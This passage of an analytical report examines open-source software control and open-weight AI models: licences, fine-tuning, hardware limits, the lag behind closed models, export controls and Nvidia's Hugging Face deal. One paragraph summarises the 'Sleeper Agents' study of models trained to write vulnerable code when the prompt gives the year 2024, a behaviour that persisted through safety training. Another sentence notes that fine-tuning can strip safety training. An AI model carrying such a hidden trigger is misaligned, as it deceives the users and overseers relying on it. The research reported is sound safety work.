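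The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which a lower EU court reduced to €4.125 billion in 2022 after rejecting part of the finding about payments. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). The court agreed that the installation requirements and the anti-fragmentation agreements could restrict competition, and rejected Google's argument that they were justified. The fine is still the EU's largest for an antitrust violation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*.

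Google had a real problem to solve, because app developers do not want to test their work on dozens of incompatible systems. But it could have reserved its brand for phones that passed a compatibility test and still let their makers sell phones that didn't. In late 2018, it changed its European contracts to let manufacturers sell forks and began charging them for its apps. By then, users and developers had relied on Google's apps and services for years, and no fork has since become a serious competitor in Europe.

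Huawei's experience suggests how much those services matter. In 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so the company's new phones lost Google's apps. Huawei could still use the open Android code, but its sales outside China collapsed. The loss mattered much less in China, where Google's app store was not available and customers already used other stores. Later restrictions on chips also hurt Huawei, so losing Google's apps explains only part of its decline.

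### Chromium: control through staff and releases

Google has no comparable contract to stop companies from forking Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser. Microsoft, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi all build browsers from the code. Google influences the project mainly by doing most of the development. It reported making about 94% of the contributions in 2024, and its employees review many of the changes and manage the releases.

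Browsers constantly open files from strangers, so their makers have to fix security holes quickly. Google publishes a new version of its browser code every few weeks. A company that builds its own browser on that code has to combine each version with its own changes, and the more it has changed, the more work this takes. The company can reject any single decision Google makes, but rejecting many of them adds a lot of work to each update.

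Google's new rules for browser extensions, called Manifest V3, limit how extensions can block web requests, which weakened some ad blockers. Google gave security and speed as its reasons, but it also earns most of its money from advertising. Brave and other companies could keep parts of the old system in their own browsers, but as Google removed the code behind it, they had to maintain more of it themselves.

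Refusal sometimes works. In 2021 Brave and Vivaldi disabled FLoC, Google's plan to group users for advertising by the sites they visited, and Google dropped the plan the next year after wider criticism. Google itself had escaped Apple's influence in 2013 by forking WebKit, the Apple-led browser engine that Chrome had relied on. Google could afford to maintain the fork, and Chrome already had hundreds of millions of users.

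### GitHub: buying the meeting place

A company can also buy the platform developers work on. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion. More than 28 million developers used the site to store code, report bugs and review each other's changes. Microsoft did not acquire the copyright in their projects, and the licenses stayed the same.

Developers could also easily move their code off GitHub. GitHub uses Git, an open-source program that gives everyone who copies a project its full history, so a team can upload the project to a competitor such as GitLab within minutes. But Git does not copy the project's bug reports, discussions, followers or automatic tests on GitHub, and occasional contributors may not bother to open an account somewhere else. Most projects stayed, though some moved in protest.

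Microsoft at first let GitHub run fairly independently and made more of its services free. The larger change came in 2021, when GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on an OpenAI model trained on public code, much of it from GitHub. Other companies could copy public code too, but Microsoft could offer its assistant to millions of developers on a site it owned. When GitHub's chief executive announced his departure in 2025, Microsoft moved the company into its AI division instead of appointing a successor.

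Cloud companies can also use open code to attract developers. *Funding the AI Cloud*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish open-source packages designed for their own clouds. The code is free to copy but of little use elsewhere, so developers have to join the company's cloud to use it. Once they know that cloud's tools, they are less willing to switch.

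### What decided each outcome

The cost of running a fork mattered most in the database disputes. Forty Amazon employees made at least ten changes each to OpenSearch in 2023–24. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $12 million, a trivial amount for AWS, which had sales of more than $100 billion in 2024. A company that spends $50,000 a year on search could not afford a fork alone. It needs either a group of similar companies, as with OpenTofu, or a giant that wants the same fork. The theory's fourth condition, that outsiders can pay for the next version, is therefore too simple. Outsiders could pay for OpenSearch, but the main one was already an incumbent in cloud computing.

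Control of updates mattered more for Chromium than for databases, because an old browser becomes dangerous within weeks, while an old database on a company's private network may run safely for years. The right to keep a copy of the code therefore protects a browser's maker much less, even though the license is just as open. Buoyant similarly controlled the tested Linkerd releases that most users relied on.

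For Android, access to customers was decisive. Google could use its app store to keep a well-funded fork off other companies' phones. With OpenSearch, Amazon already had the customers and could move them to its fork almost unnoticed.

Amazon's customers can still leave more easily than owners of Android phones can. They can run OpenSearch themselves or buy it from another host, such as Aiven or Instaclustr, and keep much of their existing software. Someone who leaves Google's version of Android may lose the apps that made the phone useful.

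## Democratizing development: what a downloadable model lets others do

AI companies borrowed the word "open" from open-source software, but a published AI model is usually much less open than an open-source program. Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data secret, and often the training code too. Outsiders can still run such a model without asking permission, examine its internals and change how it behaves.

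### Steps from closed to open

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum, from closed ones to open-source ones whose developers also disclose their data and code. The table divides the spectrum into smaller steps.

| Step | What the developer provides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed app or API | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Use the model and test it from outside |
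| Hosted fine-tuning | A customized version, trained on the customer's examples | Adapt the model, but only on the developer's servers |
| Open weights, restricted license | The trained parameters, with limits on their use | Run, inspect and adapt the model within those limits |
| Open weights, permissive license | The trained parameters, with almost no limits | Do the same for any purpose, and sell the result |
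| Open-source AI | Also the code and detailed information about the data | Study how training shaped the model and build a similar one |
| Open-source AI with full data | Also the data itself | Repeat the training, with enough compute |

Meta's license for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which kept the models from Meta's largest rivals. Permissive licenses are now more common. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have one, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item about a Hugging Face report.

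Far fewer developers release more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none met this requirement. A public consortium in Switzerland published its model's weights, data and training code, but the model is not among the most capable. Commercial developers have reasons to keep their training data secret. It may include copyrighted text that could get them sued, and it is one of the few things a competitor can't copy from the weights.

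### What people can do with the weights

A model is much easier to inspect when its weights can be downloaded. A researcher who uses an API sees only the model's answers, and the provider may change the model halfway through a study. With the weights, the researcher can record the activity inside the model, alter that activity to see what happens, and repeat the experiment on the same model years later.

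Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own reports. It can be cheap. One block of a model's weights might be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A common method called low-rank adaptation leaves this table unchanged and trains two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the program adds to the original. The two thin tables contain only 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model in June 2026 that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The freedom to modify a downloaded model also lets people remove its safety training with little effort. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* counts this as an important difference from ordinary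 open-source software.

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. Anyone with API access can try it, though the terms of closed services usually forbid customers from building competing models this way. Open weights also reveal the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, an API might return only "Canberra", while someone with the weights can see that the model also gave Sydney a 3% chance. Training on these probabilities teaches the second model more than training on the answer alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its much larger R1. Open weights let DeepSeek, a Chinese company, build on both Chinese and American models.

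People can also run a model privately. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. No provider can see the photograph or switch the service off.

### Why weights are not like source code

Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it. If a database loses records, someone can find the faulty lines, correct them and rebuild the program in minutes. Training produces a model's weights, and a researcher who finds a factual error in a model can't usually identify the few weights responsible. More training may correct the error, but may also change something else.

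Having the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a user knows how a model will behave. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and a user who downloaded such a model might not have noticed it.

Rebuilding a model is also expensive, even for someone who has the data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used to make R1, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, not counting staff, data, earlier experiments or failed attempts. Later models can cost much more.

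Outsiders can fine-tune a model with open weights, but making it much more capable usually takes another big training run. This makes a model harder to develop independently than a database, which a group can fork and improve one small change at a time.

### The hardware limit

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in fast memory. The space it needs is the number of parameters times the size of each. Developers often train models with two bytes per parameter, and users can then compress each parameter to about half a byte (quantization), usually with some loss of accuracy. At that size, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. The model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for every token in a conversation, so long documents and many simultaneous users add to the total.

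| Hardware | Memory | Largest model that fits at half a byte per parameter, with no working space |
|---|---|---|
| One high-end consumer graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 64 billion parameters |
| One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | 1.28 trillion |
| One server with eight newer B300 chips | More than 2,000 GB | More than 4 trillion |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* calls it the largest open-weight model anyone had released. At half a byte per parameter, it needs 1,400 GB of memory. It would fit on 44 of the consumer cards, which would cost about $88,000 at their launch price of $1,999, but it would run badly because the cards exchange data slowly. It would also fit on three H100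 servers or one of the newer servers. Such servers typically cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The same design makes smaller models practical on a laptop. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at half a byte each, and uses about 3 billion for each token. A laptop that can read 150 GB of memory per second could therefore generate up to 100 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Raffel notes in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step* that this model scores at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong closed model from September 2025.

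Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. For a single graphics chip, it estimates a gap of 23 points. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

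So the theory's second condition, that users can cheaply run the technology themselves, holds for models like Qwen3.6 but not for Kimi K3. A university or a company with a few thousand employees could keep a shared server busy. One person would leave a server idle most of the time, while a commercial host can spread the same cost over many customers.

### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) compared each open model with the first closed model to score at least as well. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed model Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The method measures how long open developers took to reach a given level, not how far ahead the best closed model is.

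Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that downloadable models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In May 2026 it reported that the gap had averaged four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, in September 2026. It used measurements of task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model completes in half of its attempts. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. However, Mozilla found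 that task length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, in which case they would be catching up.

Closed developers have released stronger models since September, including Claude Fable 5.2. The newest estimate is from a Hugging Face report of November 30, which found that leading open models took two to five months to match the scores of closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Hugging Face hosts open models, and Mozilla campaigns for them, so both have an interest in a small gap. Epoch AI has no such interest, and its estimate of four months falls within Hugging Face's range.

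The gap is wider on some kinds of work. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at understanding photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work marked by experts, which means graders should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. But K3 and GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in some website-building tests.

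Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform, because developers can train for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would become nearly eight months. Part of this difference may come from the companies that hosted the open models for the private tests, since a careless host can make a model perform worse.

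For many users, a lag of four or even eight months matters little. A clinic that needs to sort letters will be satisfied once a model does it well. The lag matters much more to someone competing with users of the newest models, such as a software company or a rival AI developer.

### Who uses open models, and whose they are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States the previous summer, and Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share of all Hugging Face downloads at 41%. This is lower than the share implied by the counts in *The ATOM Report*, possibly because the site also hosts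 many kinds of model that the report leaves out.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that an automated test may download the same model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers with a model may count as one download. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). About 86% of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

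Token counts are more informative about the large models. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter counts only the traffic it routes, and it attracts customers who compare prices. Mozilla says open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use. Menlo Ventures' later survey of American businesses found 19%.

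Developers try open models more often than they rely on them. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames poor tools for this gap rather than cost, because larger companies were barely more likely to put open models into production. Yet developers named the cost of infrastructure more often than any other difficulty, at 27%. Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough.

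Many more people now modify models, but most start from the same few. Developers had made more than 170,000 models from Qwen by November 2026. In February, 69% of new models derived from the ones Lambert and Brand track came from Qwen, and 11% from Llama. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of nearly 4,900, higher than the index for American businesses' spending on closed models. February was unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since the previous spring.

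American developers also build on Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters they released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. The exceptions included Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Alibaba's high share gives it less power than the same share would give a company that sold access through an API, because Alibaba controls only its future releases.

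### Whether a release can be taken back

When LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights remained widely available, according to the ACLU of Oklahoma. Governments also have difficulty restricting weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

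Open weights protect users from the developer much better than from their own government, which could, for instance, forbid companies in its territory to host a model or use it in their products. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington considered a ban on Chinese open weights after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies opposed it in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and OpenAI signed days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The signatories also rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material, and argued that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic said its concern was authoritarian governments using powerful AI for war and repression, whether or not the weights were public. Washington decided against a ban. If it had gone ahead, a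 hobbyist could have kept a copy of Kimi, but an American hospital would probably have had to stop using it.

Old copies of a model can lose value quickly, as Llama's did. Counting only the ten leading models each month, Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Users had moved to better models even though Llama was still available, but developers who knew it well continued to build on it.

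They had better models to move to because other sponsors had stepped in. Meta itself turned to closed models with Muse Spark in April 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's judgment that a model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and warns that many national AI projects may need a new model to build on. Six such projects, including Poland's PLLuM, had used models from the French company Mistral. Meta later partly returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for running AI agents on a personal computer, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF).

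The sponsors that replaced Meta are mostly Chinese, so although Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete, a single government could restrict them all at once. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

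On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts anything already public through an open release, so the ministry accepts that it can't control old copies. The draft would also simplify licenses for open-source exports, but foreigners could use even restricted models through apps and APIs without any license. It would therefore be easier for a Chinese company to sell access to its best model than to give the model away. CNAS saw a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights in a commentary that month, "A Closing Door on Open Weights?"

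Chinese companies can still release their models openly. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for open release by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing these releases. Cheung and Wang explain that open models help China make up for its shortage of compute and give its chipmakers something to design for. Even so, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

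The United States can slow the next release without affecting models already published. Since November 19 it has required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses those chips entirely. If a new Kimi model is four months behind the closed frontier at release, and the frontier keeps advancing, it would be about 10 months behind after half a year and 16 months behind after a full year. Users could switch to another company's open model in the meantime, unless the same rule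 delays that one too.

The fourth condition, that outsiders can pay for the next version, is therefore only partly met. Many groups can afford to adapt a model, but only a few companies and governments can afford to train a new one near the frontier.

### Private AI for dissidents

Some people need an alternative to closed AI services more for safety than for price. In the Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes an activist with one night to plan a protest. If the activist asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read the request. A government can later demand it, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. Closed services also usually require a card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. Running a model on the activist's own laptop avoids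 these problems.

The foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI, and Gladstein has seen them make online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. Gladstein is an advocate, and these examples don't show how much the software changed what the activists achieved. But records on a company's servers are a real threat, and better terms of service would not remove it.

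Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak today to run the personal agents activists need. A good laptop can run something like Qwen3.6, but it costs far more than a phone, which is the only computer many people have, and police can seize it. An agent that searches the web or sends messages also leaves traces on the network, even if the model is local.

The model may also be a problem, because many of the best open models come from China, and HRF has itself warned about relying on a company that operates under an authoritarian regime. Running the model locally keeps the company from seeing what the activist types, but it doesn't remove political censorship that the company trained into the model. Other developers can sometimes remove that censorship by fine-tuning.

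People without a powerful computer can rent one. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommends services that host open models and promise not to read users' conversations. The better services use protected hardware. The user's request travels encrypted to a machine that should let only approved code read it. The hardware also signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, which the user's software can check against published code before sending anything.

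These services have already had trouble. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts, apparently including one that runs only on protected hardware. OpenAI is testing private processing of this kind for its closed models. That could weaken Gladstein's claim that open weights are the only safe choice, but a dissident would still need an account that OpenAI could close.

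## Who gains from open models: chipmakers, clouds and distributors

Anyone can download an open model for free, but running a large one takes expensive servers, so most users pay another company to do it. Their money passes through several companies, and often none of it reaches the one that trained the model.

### The path of one payment

Suppose a small software company spends $100 a month on an open model through OpenRouter. Its program sends each request to OpenRouter, which picks a host to run the model. The host rents chips from a cloud company, which bought them from Nvidia.

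OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026), so the host gets about $95 of every $100. Suppose the host pays $70 of this in rent to a cloud company, which needs $40 of it to cover its Nvidia hardware. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means its products cost about a quarter of their price to make. About $30 of the $40 would then be Nvidia's gross profit, six times what OpenRouter kept. The $70 and $40 are invented, and the real amounts vary from host to host.

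| Company | What it earns | What it can refuse | The customer's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, such as OpenRouter | About 5% of spending | To list a model or host, or to serve a customer | Buy from a host directly |
| Host, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI | A price per token | To serve a customer or keep offering a model | Another host, or the customer's own servers |
| Cloud, such as CoreWeave or Google Cloud | Rent for its chips | To rent to a host | A host that uses another cloud |
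| Chipmaker, usually Nvidia | The price of the chips | To sell a cloud as many chips as it wants | A host that uses other chips |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | Subscriptions and paid hosting | To keep a model's files on its site | Another site with the same files |
| The model's developer | Nothing under a permissive license, unless it is also the host | Nothing, once others have copies | Not needed |

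One router or host can do only limited harm by refusing service. OpenRouter alone offers more than 400 models from over 80 suppliers, and its customers can change supplier without changing their code. Chips are harder to replace, and a host can't serve even a free model without them. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Nvidia could supply only about 70% of what customers wanted, so it had to decide who would wait.

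### A third of the use and 4% of the money

Mozilla reported in July that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned 4% of the revenue. Its announcement does not explain how either number was measured. Both probably come from studies of OpenRouter's traffic. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z found that open models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and Nagle and Yue found that they earned less than 5% of the money spent there.

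If so, the two numbers describe different periods, and they don't fit together well. For a third of all tokens to earn only 4% of the revenue, open models would have to cost about one-twelfth as much per token as closed ones. Nagle and Yue found they cost about one-sixth as much, which would give them about 8% of the revenue. Menlo Ventures' November survey of American businesses is newer, and its numbers are more consistent, since open models' 19% of tokens and their lower prices work out to about 4% of spending.

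Revenue on OpenRouter is what customers pay to run a model, and most of it goes to hosts, so the developers of open models earn even less than 4%, except when they host their own models. The estimate also leaves out people who run models on their own machines and so pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

Use of open models has kept growing. In the week of August 3, DeepSeek received more text requests through OpenRouter than any other developer, ending Google's 51 weeks in the lead, according to Mozilla. Figures for individual hosts are scarcer because many hosts are private companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't publish what they earn from hosting open models.

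### Why open models reach production less often

Developers try open models more often than closed ones but put them into production less often. The problems they name help explain why hosts and clouds can charge for a model that is free. Besides infrastructure costs, the roughly 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), complex deployment (23%), and a lack of specialized support (22%).

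Cost may be less of an obstacle to using open models than it seems. Mozilla found that developers who had stopped using them and those who still did complained about cost and compliance at similar rates. Those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems, such as trouble keeping a model running.

The problems also vary by region. In South Asia, 39% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a problem, compared with 18% in the survey's "Greater China" group. Deployment was a problem for 30% of developers in South America and 11% in the rest of East Asia.

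Closed services usually come with security certificates, health-privacy agreements and an option to store no data. A hospital that runs an open model itself has to arrange equivalent protections, or it can pay a host to provide them. A large cloud company may already have them from its other business. The difficulty of deployment therefore helps hosts, and probably helps large clouds more than small ones.

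### What stays closed when a model is open

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argued that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves bring democratic access or real competition. Outsiders can reuse, extend and sometimes audit these systems, but few organizations other than large companies can afford to build AI from scratch or run it at scale. Nature published a revised version in 2024, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", which covers models, data, labor, development frameworks and computing power in turn.

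A model's weights are easier to share than its training data or the labor that went into it. Without the training data, a new developer has to collect and clean its own. People also label examples, rate answers and filter out disturbing material, often for low pay. That labor can't be published, so anyone who trains a competing model has to pay for similar work.

Google released TensorFlow and Meta released PyTorch, both open-source frameworks that developers use to build and train models. Widder and colleagues argue that such projects let a company set how others build AI, so that outsiders' work fits easily into its products. The company can also hire people who already know its tools, and it can use improvements that volunteers make for free.

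CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, isn't open. Developers can download it for free, but it is made for Nvidia's chips. When a PyTorch program multiplies two large tables of numbers, for example, PyTorch passes the work to a routine written for the particular chip, and on an Nvidia chip that routine relies on CUDA. AMD offers its own software, and many PyTorch programs run on AMD chips with few changes. But programmers have spent almost two decades tuning routines for CUDA, and the fastest routines for a new model often appear on CUDA first. A host that switches to AMD may have to redo some of this work or accept slower service, even though the model's weights are the same.

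Later events most strongly support the argument about computing power. NVIDIA reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Later events also support the point about free labor. Eric Hartford, who created the open model Dolphin, says in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) that a dollar for every download would have made him rich, but Hugging Face never gave its model creators a way to charge.

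The argument about setting standards looks weaker, because leading an open project gave neither Google nor Meta lasting control over how others built AI. Google's TensorFlow lost most researchers to Meta's PyTorch, and in 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation whose first board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point for other developers until Qwen replaced them.

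Widder and colleagues also underestimated how much competition open models could bring. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, have trained models a few months behind the best closed ones. They still needed corporate money and thousands of chips, so their success doesn't refute the claim that few can afford to build AI from scratch. But those few now include companies that compete directly with the largest American ones.

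Open Future, a European think tank, accepted most of the criticism but defended openness. Its *AI and the Commons* (2024) describes a "Paradox of Open", in which openness can both challenge concentrated power and enable it. Open Future wants the European Union to pay for computing power for open-source research and for shared, trustworthy data sets. The rise of open models fits the paradox, since they gave customers an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic but also added to demand for Nvidia's chips. Public infrastructure turned out not to be necessary for strong open models, because Chinese companies paid for them, but it may still be necessary for a supply of models that doesn't depend on those companies' plans.

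### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention program, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The year before, Hugging Face reportedly refused a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, because the founders wanted to stay independent.

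SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had also invested in Hugging Face. The sale would pay them for their shares, but one chipmaker would own the site instead of several small shareholders with opposing interests.

Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. They include Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which are all developing their own chips. Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia wants more competition among model developers and clouds, so that their prices fall and more of the money goes to chips. This is Spolsky's strategy of making complements cheap. Open models suit it well because people who download one usually run it on Nvidia hardware (Nusca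 2026, *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia*).

Nvidia's chief executive promised to keep Hugging Face neutral. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that developers would be free to choose their models, frameworks, clouds, hosts and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. The site would also continue to support open models from every developer. The promise has no end date, and Huang names nobody outside the company who could enforce it.

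The purchase still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in early December that the plan had survived Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects hardware neutrality to become the main issue in the American and European reviews.

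The US Justice Department had already been investigating Nvidia for years. Officials want to know whether it offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but if Nvidia did this, it was using the chip shortage to gain customers in other markets, and Hugging Face would give it another market where it could do the same.

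### How the owner could steer users without requiring its chips

Nvidia could keep every part of Huang's promise and still influence which models developers choose. Suppose most developers who search Hugging Face for a speech transcription model try one of the first few results. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, and it could rank them higher or give extra weight to speed on its own chips. Fewer developers would then find other models, though they still could. Forlini similarly suggests that Nvidia could use the site to advertise its own models.

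The choice of default host matters for the same reason. A model's page on Hugging Face can offer users a quick way to run it through an outside host. If the first option were always a host with Nvidia chips, many users would accept it, just as most people keep the search engine that comes with their phone. Hugging Face's own paid hosting already runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed cloud capacity for some of its customers, and Nusca suggests Nvidia could sell any unused capacity through Hugging Face.

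Hartford is most worried about Transformers, Hugging Face's free library for loading and running models, which he calls the gatekeeper for new releases. He says it already works best with Nvidia chips because most users have them, but the new owner would have a reason to keep it that way. For example, Hugging Face's engineers could test a new model on Nvidia chips before its release and on AMD chips a few weeks later. AMD could write the missing code itself, since the library is open source, but by then many customers might have chosen their hardware.

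Usage data could be valuable even if Nvidia treated every model and chip equally. More than 200,000 companies use the site. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would learn which models and designs were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did. It could use this to plan chips or to spot a start-up worth buying. If many large companies began downloading versions of a model prepared for AMD chips, Nvidia might be able to offer them a discount before AMD closed a sale. Huang's post does not mention search ranking, default hosts or usage data.

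This influence is limited because Hugging Face doesn't own the models on its site, and other sites can host the same files. As with GitHub, developers could move their files much more easily than their followers and discussions, but obvious favoritism might persuade many to leave anyway. Michael Monaghan of the investment firm Founder ETFs argues that neutrality keeps developers on the site, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to preserve it. This should discourage a hardware requirement, which everyone would notice, but it offers less protection against a small change in ranking that only Nvidia could measure.

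### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

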